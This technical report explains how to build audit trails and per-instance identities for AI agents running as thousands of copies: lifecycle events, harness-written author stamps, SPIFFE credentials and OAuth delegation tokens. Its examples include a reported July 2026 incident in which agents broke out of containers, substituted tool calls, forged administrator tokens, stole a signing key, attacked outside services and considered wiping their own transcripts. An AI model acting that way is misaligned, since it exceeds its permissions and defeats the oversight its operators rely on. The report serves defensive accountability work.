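# Designing audit trails for AI agents that run as many concurrent instances

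## Why ordinary logs fall short when one AI agent runs as many instances

An audit trail is a set of records that lets someone else establish afterward what happened, who did it and on whose authority. Banks, hospitals and system administrators have long kept such trails. In most of them, each person has an account, and each line of the log carries an account name. This arrangement poorly suits AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks by acting on other software, because one agent can run as dozens or thousands of simultaneous copies that share a model, a name and often a password. A log may then record every action correctly without showing which copy performed it.

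### The parts of an agent

The *model* is the trained neural network. It takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or query a database on its own. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input and carries out its *tool calls*, which are the model's written requests to act on something outside itself, such as running a command or reading a web page. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's testing guide, makes the same distinction and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Because the harness executes each tool call and puts the result into the model's next input, it is the natural place to keep records.

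An *instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own sequence of actions and its own context, meaning the instructions, earlier steps and results available to the model at a given moment. A *run* is the span from the start of an instance to its end, including any pause or restart. People say "the agent" for both the product and a single copy of it, so the statement "The agent deleted the table" may be true without identifying which copy did it.

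Instances also start other instances. The program or agent that starts them and gives them work is the *orchestrator*, and an instance started by another instance is a *subagent*. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes how this usually works. The model decides when to start subagents and how many. A subagent normally receives only a written prompt from its parent, without the parent's conversation. The subagent's tool calls and their results stay in its own context. Only its final message goes back to the parent, which may summarise it before any human reads it. Subagents can start more subagents, so one user request can produce a tree of instances.

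Each instance leaves a *transcript*, the record of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. A transcript is only indirect evidence of what happened outside the instance. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent says at the end of its transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. An investigator therefore needs records from both ends of a tool call and a way to match them.

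### Debugging logs, audit trails and accountability

Most agent systems already keep extensive logs so that developers can find out why a run failed. Developers can fill gaps in these logs from their own knowledge of the system, run the task again, or record more detail next time, and they lose little if a file disappears after a month. An audit trail is for outsiders, who may read it long after the event, cannot repeat the event, and may have reason to distrust whoever kept the records. Claude Code, for example, stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file that outlives the main conversation but is deleted after a clean-up period. This is sensible for resuming unfinished work, but an inquiry that opens after the files are deleted cannot use them.

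*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three ideas that are often conflated in discussions of agent logs. *Accountability*, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system has *auditability* if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The paper's running example is a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email for a human operator. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. An auditor can assign responsibility for the disclosure only if the system saved the necessary evidence the day before.

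Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This nearly follows from their definitions, but it has a limit, since a contract or a court could make a company pay for what its agents did even if no one learned which instance acted. The company still wouldn't know what caused the damage, though, so it would have no basis for deciding what to fix.

On one account, a defensible audit has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted. Ordinary logs fall short in ways that are easy to miss. A log may record a database call but omit the query and the data returned. It may show that an email was sent but omit that a policy check blocked the first version, the agent changed the content and tried again, and a human approved the second version. Without those steps, an auditor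 cannot tell a clean execution from a retry designed to get around the rule.

In many-instance systems, the most important information that ordinary logs lose is who was responsible for an action. Suppose agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log correctly attributes the call to B but doesn't connect it to A. Nian and colleagues report the same weakness in Aegis, their own group's tool for intercepting tool calls before they run. Aegis saves the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision, but it identifies only the immediate executor and the session, not the full chain of delegation.

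Nian and colleagues argue that a commercial tracing dashboard, usually sold as an "observability" tool, can display every prompt and tool name and still lack approvals, the identity of callers and any protection against later changes. Their stronger claim, that observability tools leave responsibility and the integrity of evidence entirely unaddressed, rests largely on one 2024 survey of 17 such tools, and products have changed since. For instance, one of Anthropic's developer kits now attaches an identifier to each message that a subagent produces. However, that identifier is in the harness's own message stream. Unless someone arranges to pass it on, a database at the other end of a tool call receives only a credential.

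### Why one account no longer means one actor

An account name identifies an employee well enough because the employee is one person who stays for months or years, remembers at least roughly what they did, and can answer questions about it. Very little of this is true of an AI agent's instances.

The number of instances and messages alone would strain an ordinary log. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an effort that produced 2.7 million messages, or eight to nine a second, in which a group on the order of 10,000 simultaneous instances reached a proof about 88 hours after the first launch. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that two months earlier, roughly 1,200 instances that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on a shared message board, and about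 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Names and habits do not help much in telling apart instances of one agent. An investigator who suspects that two employees used one login can look for differences in working hours, phrasing or skill. Instances of one agent share a model and a harness, and may even have the same task, so the log shows the same name, such as "coding-agent", on every line, and the style of the work reveals little about which instance did it.

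Credentials often fail to distinguish instances that share a name, because many agents work under shared accounts or a person's identity. In a survey reported in the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 43% of organisations had agents working under a shared or generic service account, 31% let them operate under a human user's identity, and 36% assigned the agent a dedicated identity. Organisations often used several of these arrangements at once. A dedicated identity separates the agent from the staff, but it doesn't separate one instance from another if all of them log in with it. The survey asked about agents rather than instances,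 so the share of organisations that can tell instances apart is probably lower than any of these figures suggests.

A subagent may exist only for the minutes it takes to search some files. That is too short for any account-opening procedure designed for staff, and by the time someone reads the log, there may be no running instance left to question. Some instances are resumed later. In Claude Code, a resumed subagent keeps its full history of tool calls, results and reasoning, so it can continue where it left off even after a day's pause. But a *container reset* can erase part of that continuity. It returns the container, the isolated environment in which an instance works, to an earlier state, and sometimes does the same to the instance's context. The instance then continues as though it had done nothing since that state, even though its actions have already affected the outside world.

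Copying causes the opposite problem, because two instances can both report an action that only one of them took. Claude Code allows a *fork*, a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far, and the model can create one without special configuration. The fork's context therefore includes actions that only the parent took. If an investigator asked each of them whether it had changed a certain file before the split, both could answer yes, and each would be reporting its context accurately.

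Finally, one instance can influence another without contacting it, as is normal in large coding teams. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes agents at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, that recorded their decisions in shared design documents and maintained a "field guide" that every agent received at startup. These files save agents a lot of repeated discovery, but one mistaken line can steer instances that start hours later, with no message or delegation linking the writer to the reader. Even a log that correctly identified the acting instance would not show where the idea came from.

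### A small invented incident

In this fictional example, an engineer named Maria gives a coding agent a job, and an orchestrator divides the work among several instances.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The orchestrator starts instances A, B and C of the same coding agent for Maria. |
| 14:02 | B writes a shared note stating that the database table `orders_archive` is unused. |
| 14:03 | A container reset returns B to its 14:01 state. B has no memory of the note. |
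| 14:04 | C starts a subagent, C1. |
| 14:05 | C1 reads the note. |
| 14:06 | C1 deletes `orders_archive`. |

A, B, C and C1 all use one database credential, so the database log records all their actions under the same account, `agent_svc`. Someone who opens that log at 15:00 finds only one line about the incident, which shows that `agent_svc` deleted a table at 14:06.

With only four instances, the investigator could search every transcript for the deletion command. This might well work if the harness kept all four transcripts, its clock agreed with the database's, and no other instance issued a similar command at about the same time. Each condition gets harder to meet as the number of instances grows. The search would also find only the command itself, not the steps that led to it.

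The investigator first has to establish which instance acted. The account name could refer to any of four instances, so it doesn't distinguish A, which was not involved, from C1.

Once it is clear that C1 acted, the next question is what C1 knew at the time, meaning what its context contained at 14:06. It had read a statement that the table was unused. The investigation also needs to establish whether C1 had any other evidence, and whether it could tell who had written the statement and how the writer had checked. B can't help answer these questions. Its context goes back to 14:01 and contains no trace of writing the note, so if Maria asks B about it and B denies writing it, the denial will be an honest mistake.

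Someone must also work out who authorised the deletion. Maria asked for a piece of work, the orchestrator turned her request into tasks, and C wrote the prompt that started C1. Any of the three may have given permission to delete the table, or none of them may have. The database checked only that `agent_svc` had the right to delete tables, which doesn't show whether Maria wanted this one deleted.

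The investigator also may not be able to trust the record. The note is a shared file, so another instance could have rewritten it after 14:05, and an administrator may be able to edit the database log. If the reset rolled back B's transcript along with its context, the only document connecting B with the note is gone, and nothing in the remaining records would show the investigator that it was missing.

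## Deciding what counts as one instance and giving it an identifier

A platform can give each instance an identifier only after someone has decided where one instance ends and the next begins. This is easy for A, which starts, works and stops. It is harder for B, which kept its task after the reset at 14:03 but lost two minutes of its history. A designer could reasonably call it the same instance or a new one. If nobody decides, some field in the log will still either change or stay the same at 14:03, so the system will follow an undocumented rule.

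### The candidate units

Designers have at least seven units to choose from, listed here from broad to narrow.

| Unit | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which systems might share a fault in the trained network? | Whose agent acted? |
| Configured agent (a model with its instructions, tools and permissions) | Did the settings allow this action? | Which copy with these settings acted? |
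| Deployment (a configured agent installed for one organisation or purpose) | Who operates it and can shut it down? | Which task was the action part of? |
| Run | What did one copy do from start to end? | What did it remember at a given moment? |
| Context window (the text available to the model at one time) | What did the model know when it acted? | What had the same copy done before its context changed? |
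| Container | Which files and processes were within reach? | Which instance acted, if several shared the container? |
| Single model call | Which output requested the action? | What was the action for? |

The first three cannot separate A from C1. The container seems more promising because the platform explicitly creates and destroys it, but it can outlive the instance inside it. In the July 2026 incident, Wijk and colleagues traced one message to a background script that an instance had launched, which posted to the board whenever a certain file-archiving program ran. The message appeared about three and a half hours after that instance's transcript broke off. They thought the instance was probably still running and the end of its transcript was missing, but the container may have kept running after the instance ended. The container's identifier would be the same in both cases, so it could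 not be used to tell them apart.

That leaves the run and the context window as serious candidates for the basic unit. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as a context window together with the user who began it, which is roughly one chat session. The paper focuses mainly on outside parties, such as a bank, that have to decide whether to deal with an AI system. That decision depends on the history that shapes the system's behaviour, and one instance's history doesn't affect another instance unless they interact or act on something they share.

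An audit trail also has to follow one worker through changes to its memory, so the run is the better basis for defining an instance, with finer divisions marked inside it. Chan and colleagues point out that linking each instance to its ancestors makes different ways of drawing the boundary equivalent for their purposes. Logging every link between instances matters more than defining the boundary perfectly.

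### Rules for the hard cases

Most hard cases can be settled by asking whether the earlier copy and the later one could both go on acting. If they could, they are two instances and need two identifiers. If only one can continue, it keeps its identifier and the platform logs what changed.

When the harness resends a failed tool call, the instance hasn't changed, so the second attempt needs only a new call number. If the orchestrator instead gives up on an instance and restarts the task with another, the replacement gets a new identifier and a link to the instance it replaces. The first instance may still be running after a timeout, and a shared identifier would hide the fact that there are two. Chan and colleagues also count a regenerated chat response as a new instance, because a user can continue from either version. If the harness permanently discards the first version, a new call number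 is enough.

An instance that pauses and resumes keeps its identifier because its full history is restored. Its restart number, which starts at 0, goes up by one. This number also guards against an easily missed fault, where two processes load the same saved history and both continue. If the platform issues each restart number only once, the second process has to register as a copy.

When the harness copies a context, each copy gets a new identifier, a link to the original and a note of the point where they split. The original keeps its identifier if it continues. Everything before the split belongs to the original alone, even if a copy later reports otherwise. Chan and colleagues also treat such branches as separate instances, and they add merges, in which software combines two contexts into a third. The merged instance gets its own identifier and has two parents, since both could continue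 separately. An ordinary subagent's final message to its parent is not a merge, because the parent only receives another input.

When a long run fills the context window, the harness may replace the older part with a summary. The identifier stays the same because only one line of action continues. If an instance were defined strictly by its context window, each summary would start a new one, and a week-long job could look like the work of dozens of actors. The summary may omit something important, so the platform should save both the summary and the text it replaced.

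An instance that switches models mid-run should keep its identifier, because its context, task and permissions carry over and only one copy continues. This is less clear-cut, because the new model may have different faults, and some investigators would rather treat it as a new actor. The audit trail should record the model version at every call instead of once at the start.

Starting a subagent always creates a new instance, because the parent can keep working while the subagent runs. The record should name the instance that started the subagent and, separately, any instance whose context it copied.

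When a container reset returns B to an earlier state, B keeps its identifier, its restart number goes up by one, and the platform preserves the records from 14:01 to 14:03. B keeps the identifier because it never runs alongside its earlier self and it keeps its task and its place in the team. This is the most contestable case, since one could also say that the old instance ended at 14:03 and a new one branched off from the 14:01 state, which would fit Chan and colleagues' treatment of branches. Calling B a new instance would also work if the platform logged the link to the old one. Under either approach, the audit trail fails if B carries on and the log doesn't show the break.

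Wijk and colleagues found a real case of this. To check how complete their transcripts were, they sampled 100 messages from the board and had AI agents search for the tool call that had written each one. The agents found 93. Two of the other seven messages came from a single instance, written during a period that a reset later erased from its memory and transcript. The reset did not remove the messages from the board, and the instance later remarked in its reasoning that it saw messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Restart numbers would have shown that the messages were written before the reset and that the instance was reading them after it.

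The investigators estimated that resets erased only 3–4% of what these instances did after finding the board. The erased activity could still be important, because some instances considered deliberately triggering a reset to wipe recent entries from their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July. The platform should therefore log resets from outside the container.

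### The layered identifier and its events

Each record should include several identifiers, because no single one is enough to answer all the questions in the first table. The example below shows the identifiers for the invented incident, with short values in place of the long random ones a real platform would issue.

| Field | A | B | C | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | `m4` | `m4` | `m4` | `m4` |
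| Configuration fingerprint | `f83a` | `f83a` | `f83a` | `f83a` |
| Run | `R7` | `R7` | `R7` | `R7` |
| Instance | `A` | `B` | `C` | `C1` |
| Restart number | 0 | 0, then 1 from 14:03 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent | orchestrator | orchestrator | orchestrator | `C` |

The configuration fingerprint is a short value computed from the instructions, tools, permissions and harness version, so changing any of them changes the value. The run field identifies the orchestrator's run, which began with Maria's request, so a search for `R7` finds everything that followed from her request. An instance's own run doesn't need a separate identifier because it begins and ends with the instance.

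These should be separate fields, because a single string combining them would change whenever the model did. Only the instance value has to be unique and permanent. Chan and colleagues similarly separate an identifier, which may be random, from the attributes attached to it, such as the instance's creator or its past incidents.

The platform must issue the instance value, because names that instances choose collide. On the message board, many took their names from their task numbers, and three instances with the same task went by 23619B, 23619E and 23619F. Wijk and colleagues found that a name usually stayed with one instance, but there were mix-ups, and one instance admitted in a post that it had accidentally impersonated another. Issuing unique values prevents such accidents, but proving that a record's identifier is genuine requires additional mechanisms.

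Six lifecycle events keep the fields up to date:

- Start: all the fields above, plus the prompt that the instance received.
- Copy: the original instance and the point of the split.
- Reset: the state restored, the new restart number, and whether the files, the context or both went back.
- Resume: the saved history that the harness loaded and the new restart number.
- Hand over: a summary replacing a full context, a new model taking over, or another instance taking on the task.
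- End: the time and the cause.

In the July incident, PHASEONE10841, the instance that had founded the board, met a newer instance with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and handed over its notes in a file. The newer instance went on to direct hundreds of others. A log that identified instances by task would have shown the two as one continuous actor.

The incident also shows why the end event needs to record a cause. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the instances on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspected that an outside process had killed them, but could not establish why they stopped.

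In the invented incident, the platform would log these events before the deletion:

| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Start `A`, `B`, `C` | Run `R7`; parent: orchestrator |
| 14:03 | Reset `B` | Back to the 14:01 state; restart number 0 → 1; earlier records kept |
| 14:04 | Start `C1` | Run `R7`; parent: `C` |

Each instance would also get an end event when it finished. The note from 14:02 now belongs to `B` with restart number 0. When Maria questions `B` at 15:00, she is talking to `B` with restart number 1.

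### What existing log fields identify

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, sets out common field names for AI agents in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The fields include a model version, an agent name, a conversation ID, a response ID that identifies a single model call, and an agent ID described only as the agent's unique identifier. According to the tianpan.co engineering blog post *Agent Identifiability* (2026), the agent ID is typically the value a vendor assigns to a stored assistant, and it doesn't identify the instance working on a particular task or connect one attempt with the next.

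Cloudflare, whose hosting platform displays these fields, tells developers that the agent ID names the "stable agent instance or resource" and gives the example `booking-agent-production`. In this report's terms, that example identifies a deployment, so searching by that ID for one instance could return the records of every copy in production.

The conversation ID comes closer, but it can merge a parent with its subagents. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal from the developers of an open-source website system, describes a thread tag that is identical for parent and subagent calls. Such a tag would cover both C and C1. The standard also has no field for the parent agent. The closest is the parent *span*, the timed operation that contains the current one, but tianpan.co warns that the two are not equivalent.

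For now, a team that wants an audit trail has to add its own fields and also fill in the standard ones for its dashboards. It should document the fields it adds. Drupal's developers complain that nobody owns their informal tags, and that a new one shipped before any existing tool could read it. OpenTelemetry still marks its agent fields as in development, so it may later add a proper instance field.

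### Testing whether a system follows its own rule

A written rule is of little use if the software follows a different one. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) offers a test for this. The paper is about record systems in general, but its method applies to agents with little change.

The declared rule sorts a finite set of records into groups, each of which should refer to one thing. The software sorts the same records again through its behaviour, for instance by the identifiers that it assigns. Write *r* ~ *s* when the declared rule puts records *r* and *s* together, and *T*(*r*) for the way the software treats *r*. A *divergence witness* is then a pair for which

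*r* ~ *s* and *T*(*r*) ≠ *T*(*s*).

One such pair proves that the software splits something the rule treats as one, and a program can find every such pair by checking all the pairs.

In one of Case's examples, a monitoring station's record forks into two continuations at the same site, each with its own sensor. The declared rule identifies a station by its site, so all three records concern one station. But the software identifies a station by its sensor's serial number, so it counts three stations. Every record is accurate and none contradicts another, so an ordinary consistency check finds nothing wrong.

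The same fault could easily affect B. Suppose the harness uses a session number as the instance identifier and issues a new number whenever a container restarts. Under the rule above, B's note and B's first action after the reset belong to the same instance, but the harness gives them different identifiers, and the two records form a divergence witness.

A system that passes can later fail even if its software hasn't changed. If a newly recovered log entry shows that instance Y was instance X resumed, the rule now joins records that the software kept separate. The result also depends on whether the auditor found every mechanism that affects identity.

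A bigger limitation for systems with many instances is that the test catches only splits. Case deliberately lets a single field merge things that the rule separates, because another field may tell them apart. The database account `agent_svc` would therefore pass, even though it merges A, B, C and C1. An auditor of agent logs also needs to check that, for each pair of instances the rule separates, some field in their records distinguishes them.

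### How fine the identifiers should be

The main argument for fine-grained identifiers is that software can group detailed records later by run, configuration or deployment, but nobody can tell which instance produced a record labelled only `agent_svc`.

The six fields need little storage. If they took 100 bytes per record, OpenAI's effort with 2.7 million messages would have needed about 270 megabytes for them. Cloudflare charges by the event, at $0.60 per million beyond the 20 million a month included in its paid plan, so adding a field to an existing record does not add a billable event. Lifecycle events do add records, but only a handful for most instances.

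Names also affect how easily staff can search the records. Cloudflare advises developers to use one shared agent name and not to derive it from a request, conversation or user, because that would fill the dashboard with distinct names. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, asks for a unique name for each agent in a multi-agent workflow. If that includes copies of the same agent, no naming scheme can satisfy both. Recording the shared name and the instance identifier separately avoids the conflict, since staff can browse by name and filter by instance when something goes wrong.

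Privacy is the hardest of the three. A random instance value reveals almost nothing by itself, but the run field leads back to Maria, and the parent links would show an outside service how her company divides its work. Chan and colleagues suggest that attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, as with critical infrastructure, and that different parties could see different attributes. They concede that anyone who obtains a user's identity can pass it on.

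*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning within one organisation's systems, from global ones that work across the internet. It proposes mapping one to the other so that an agent's home organisation can vouch for it. The same mapping can limit disclosure if an outside database stores one opaque value for each instance and Maria's company keeps the table that connects it to `C1`, `C` and `R7`. The database's owner could then tell two instances apart without learning anything else about them, but would depend on the company to keep the table and give access to it after an incident.

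## Stamping each action with an author that can be trusted

The identifier `C1` helps an investigator only if it is on the right records. The *author stamp* is the part of a record that shows which instance performed the action, and its value as evidence depends on who filled it in and who else could have. In the invented incident, the stamp on the deletion was only `agent_svc`, the account that all four instances shared.

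### Four ways to fill in the author field

| Source of the name | Who could falsify it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| The agent names itself | Anyone who can write to the field, including the instance | Someone with access wrote that name |
| The harness writes the name | Whoever controls the harness or its records | The operator's software attributed the call to that instance |
| The receiving service derives it from a credential | Anyone holding the credential, its issuer, or the service's operator | The caller held that credential |
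| The instance signs with its own key | Anyone who can use the key, or whoever vouches for its owner | A holder of the key signed this exact content |

An instance that names itself can give the wrong name without lying. For example, a fork may keep using the name in the conversation it copied. A self-chosen name can suggest who acted but doesn't prove it, much like the author field in Git, a version control system whose users type in their own names.

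The harness runs every tool call, so it can write `C1` beside the call without input from the model. This label is reliable as long as the instance cannot reach the software that writes it. In the July incident, some agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that executed their tool calls. They could then appear to run one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of substituted tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small tests. The substitution changed the actions shown in a transcript but not the instance it was attributed to, so a transcript could identify the correct instance and still misreport what it did.

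A receiving service, such as a database, can log the owner of the credential as the author of an action and ignore what the caller writes about itself. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) ask services to record each request as they observe it, not as the agent reports it. But the credential's owner may not be the caller, because most passwords, keys and tokens are *bearer* credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. If Hugging Face's logs took the author from the token, they would have attributed the agents' actions to uninvolved users.

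A signature removes some of this dependence on the service. A program outside the model signs the request with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the content since. If that program is the harness, the signature proves little more than the harness's own stamp. A signed request also shows only that a key holder asked for a deletion, so auditors still need the database's own record to show that the deletion happened.

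For actions on outside systems, the most useful default is to give each instance its own credential, have the receiving service derive the author stamp from that credential, and keep a harness record to check the stamp against. Signing individual requests is worth adding where the parties may later dispute what an instance asked for.

### What a shared credential did in OpenAI's systems

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes an arrangement much like `agent_svc`. OpenAI's research agents needed software packages but were not supposed to reach the internet, so the company let them fetch packages through Artifactory, an internal package repository. By design, many of the containers used the same Artifactory credential.

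In May 2026, agents began leaving notes for one another in the repository. They didn't need to exploit a vulnerability, because their shared credential already allowed it. The account name on a note would have shown only that one of the many agents with that credential had written it. A network address or container record might have narrowed the search.

The shared credential also gave every holder the same starting point for an attack. On 26 June, an agent used it to obtain a legitimate refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The agent submitted it with a forged administrator token. Artifactory failed to reject the forgery and returned a valid administrator token. Agents then used administrator access to create two accounts, `karchive7dee-admin` and `minizfe78`. The names were distinctive, but because agents had chosen them, they were no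 better proof of who was acting than a handle on the message board.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, as part of its response to an outage. The main message board that Wijk and colleagues studied started two days later, so the shared credential does not explain the attribution problems there. That board seems to have required no login. One agent noted in its reasoning that it could browse the repository without authentication, and on 9 July Artifactory issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year. Removing a shared account improves attribution only if something more specific replaces it.

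The investigators therefore had to match messages to transcripts. They were not confident that a handle usually referred to one instance until their third visit, when OpenAI gave them a much fuller set of transcripts.

### Giving an instance its own short-lived credential

Cloud engineers have faced a similar problem for years, because large applications also run as many short-lived copies. They solve it with *workload identity*, in which the platform gives a running program a credential based on what the platform can observe about it, so no one has to install a password beforehand. One such system, SPIFFE, is a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE as a possible way to identify agents.

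For C1, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. At 14:04, the platform registers `C1` with an identity server, together with facts that only C1's container should match, such as the container's unique number.
2. The container starts, and a program inside it asks a helper on the same machine for a credential. The helper has already proved to the server which machine it is running on.
3. The helper asks the operating system and the container platform which process made the request. It doesn't rely on anything the process says about itself.
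4. If the answers match the registration, the server signs a certificate that links the name `C1` to a public key. The certificate might last an hour. The matching private key stays on the machine.
5. When C1 connects to another service, it presents the certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The service checks the identity server's signature and the expiry time.
6. The helper renews the certificate while C1 is running. When C1 ends, the platform deletes the registration and the last certificate soon expires.

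Engineers commonly register a service rather than each running copy, so every container started from the same software gets the same name. This is fine for deciding whether a program may use a database, but an audit trail still couldn't show which instance acted, the same problem as with `agent_svc` despite the better cryptography. The registration has to include something unique to the instance.

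A harness may also run several instances in one process. The operating system then cannot distinguish calls made by C from calls made by C1. The harness has to hold a separate credential for each instance and use the right one for each tool call, so the stamp is only as trustworthy as the harness. If C1 must not be able to act as C, the two need separate containers, or at least separate processes.

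Resets and copies can also undermine this arrangement. If a container's saved state includes the private key, restoring that state in two places produces two instances that can both prove they are C1. The platform should keep keys out of saved states and issue a new credential at every copy, resume or reset. In the example, B would get a new credential at 14:03, marked with restart number 1.

### Putting Maria and C1 in the same token

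A certificate for C1 lets the database identify which instance is calling, but doesn't show that the instance is working for Maria. Systems usually add that information with OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to another without sharing the user's password. An OAuth token contains fields called *claims*, and the `sub` (subject) claim identifies the person or program the token is about.

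If C1 received a token that named only Maria, the database would log the deletion as hers. OAuth Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 8693, calls this *impersonation* and offers *delegation* as an alternative. A delegated token keeps Maria as the subject and adds an `act` claim for the party acting on her behalf. It takes two exchanges to produce C1's token:

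1. Maria signs in, and her company's token service issues a token with her as the subject.
2. C sends that token to the token service with its own credential. The service checks both, confirms that C may act for Maria, and issues a token with Maria as subject and C as actor.
3. C starts C1 and passes it the new token. C1 sends this to the token service with its own credential.
4. The service issues a third token in which C1 is the current actor and C appears inside C1's `act` claim as the previous one.

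The token that C1 shows the database would look something like this, with readable values in place of the real ones:

```
{
  "iss": "company-token-service",
  "sub": "maria",
  "aud": "orders-database",
  "exp": "14:09",
  "scope": "tables.read tables.delete",
  "act": {
    "sub": "C1",
    "act": { "sub": "C" }
  },
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-C1-key" },
  "run": "R7",
  "restart": 0
}
```

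The claims `iss`, `aud` and `exp` give the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time. The `cnf` claim ties the token to C1's key, so a copy posted on a message board would be useless without that key. The company added `run` and `restart` as custom claims. The token doesn't list the orchestrator because, in this example, the orchestrator is ordinary software that starts instances without taking on Maria's authority. If it were an agent with its own credential, it would appear inside C's `act` claim.

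The database needs a small change so that it logs these claims instead of only an account name. Its record of the deletion would then change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:06 | 14:06 |
| Action | Delete `orders_archive` | Delete `orders_archive` |
| Acting instance | `agent_svc` | `C1`, restart 0 |
| On behalf of | Not recorded | `maria` |
| Passed through | Not recorded | `C` |
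| Run | Not recorded | `R7` |

This identifies the instance, so nobody has to search through transcripts. It also helps establish who authorised the deletion, because the token service can log what C and C1 each asked for. If C had requested only `tables.read` for C1, the database would have refused the deletion. The token still cannot show whether Maria wanted this table deleted.

The delegation chain is weaker evidence than the name of the current actor. Under RFC 8693, earlier actors are informational, and services are not to base access decisions on them. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain. It also doesn't specify whether an instance that exchanges a token twice should appear in the chain twice.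 This may be tolerable inside Maria's company, because one token service checked each step and can keep its own log. But an outside company that receives the token has to take the earlier steps on trust.

All of this depends on protecting the token service's signing key. On 13 July, agents ran code inside Artifactory, stole the key it used to sign tokens, and forged an administrator token that Artifactory accepted. Six days later, agents in a separate run found leftover key material in the repository's cache and forged another administrator token. Anyone who had the equivalent key at Maria's company could write a valid token naming any person and any instance. The token service should therefore keep this key where no agent can reach it and log every token it issues, so that a valid token with no matching log entry is easy to notice.

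### How the agents tried to solve the problem themselves

Agents on the July message board ran into the same problem and invented part of the solution. They could identify each other only by self-chosen handles. Since anyone could post under any name, one agent reasoned that another might be spoofing messages. The accidental impersonation mentioned earlier, discovered at about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, had triggered an unwanted response.

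An agent called CDA23 then announced that future "GO" messages, which gave others permission to proceed, would need a signature. It posted a public key for Ed25519, a common signature method, beside its handle, so readers could check any signature it added to the end of a message. CDA23 had a practical reason to want signatures, because it was coordinating many agents that day, including in the attack on Artifactory.

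The idea spread quickly. By about 08:00, one agent had verified CDA23's first signed message and two later ones, and posted that it had done so. Another created a key pair that it planned to use only for high-stakes approvals and acknowledgements. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents that posted public keys by the end of the day, and 429 signed messages.

The scheme established continuity. If two messages verified against the same public key, someone with the same private key had signed both, so an agent could no longer post convincingly as CDA23 by mistake. But the scheme lacked a *root of trust*, a party that everyone already relies on and that can confirm which instance a key belongs to. Wijk and colleagues note that the only evidence linking a key to an agent was the agent's initial claim to a name. An agent could have claimed someone else's handle by posting a key for it first,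 or passed for five agents by posting five keys under five names. In the SPIFFE example, the identity server fills this gap by checking the container before it links a key to `C1`.

Even without a root of trust, the signatures could help an investigator. If a transcript shows an instance creating a key, every message signed with that key probably came from that instance, unless it shared the key or someone stole it.

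Signatures also give no protection when readers don't check them. One agent considered whether to verify a signature, noted that the message looked as if an agent called FreshX had signed it, and ran a script. It then posted that it had acted on signed authorisation, but Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had checked. The harness should verify each signature before a message enters the instance's context, rather than leaving that decision to the model, and should reject or clearly label any message that fails. It should also require the signed text to include a time and an intended recipient, because otherwise anyone can repost an old approval with its signature intact.

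### Whether thousands of credentials are manageable

The obvious objection to all this is the administrative work. Organisations already struggle to keep track of employees' accounts, and an agent that starts thousands of instances would add thousands of credentials that someone has to create, renew and cancel. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the quickest way to get it working. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) warns that teams will cut corners if security requirements are too burdensome.

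The objection is strong when people manage credentials by hand. With workload identity, staff write the rule for issuing credentials, and software applies it when each instance starts. C1's credential expires by itself, so nobody has to remember to cancel it. A single long-lived `agent_svc` password is easier to set up, but replacing it after a leak means finding every program that uses it.

Frequent token renewal takes little computing power. If each of the roughly 10,000 simultaneous instances in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort had renewed its token every five minutes, the token service would have issued about 33 tokens a second. One ordinary processor core can produce thousands of signatures a second.

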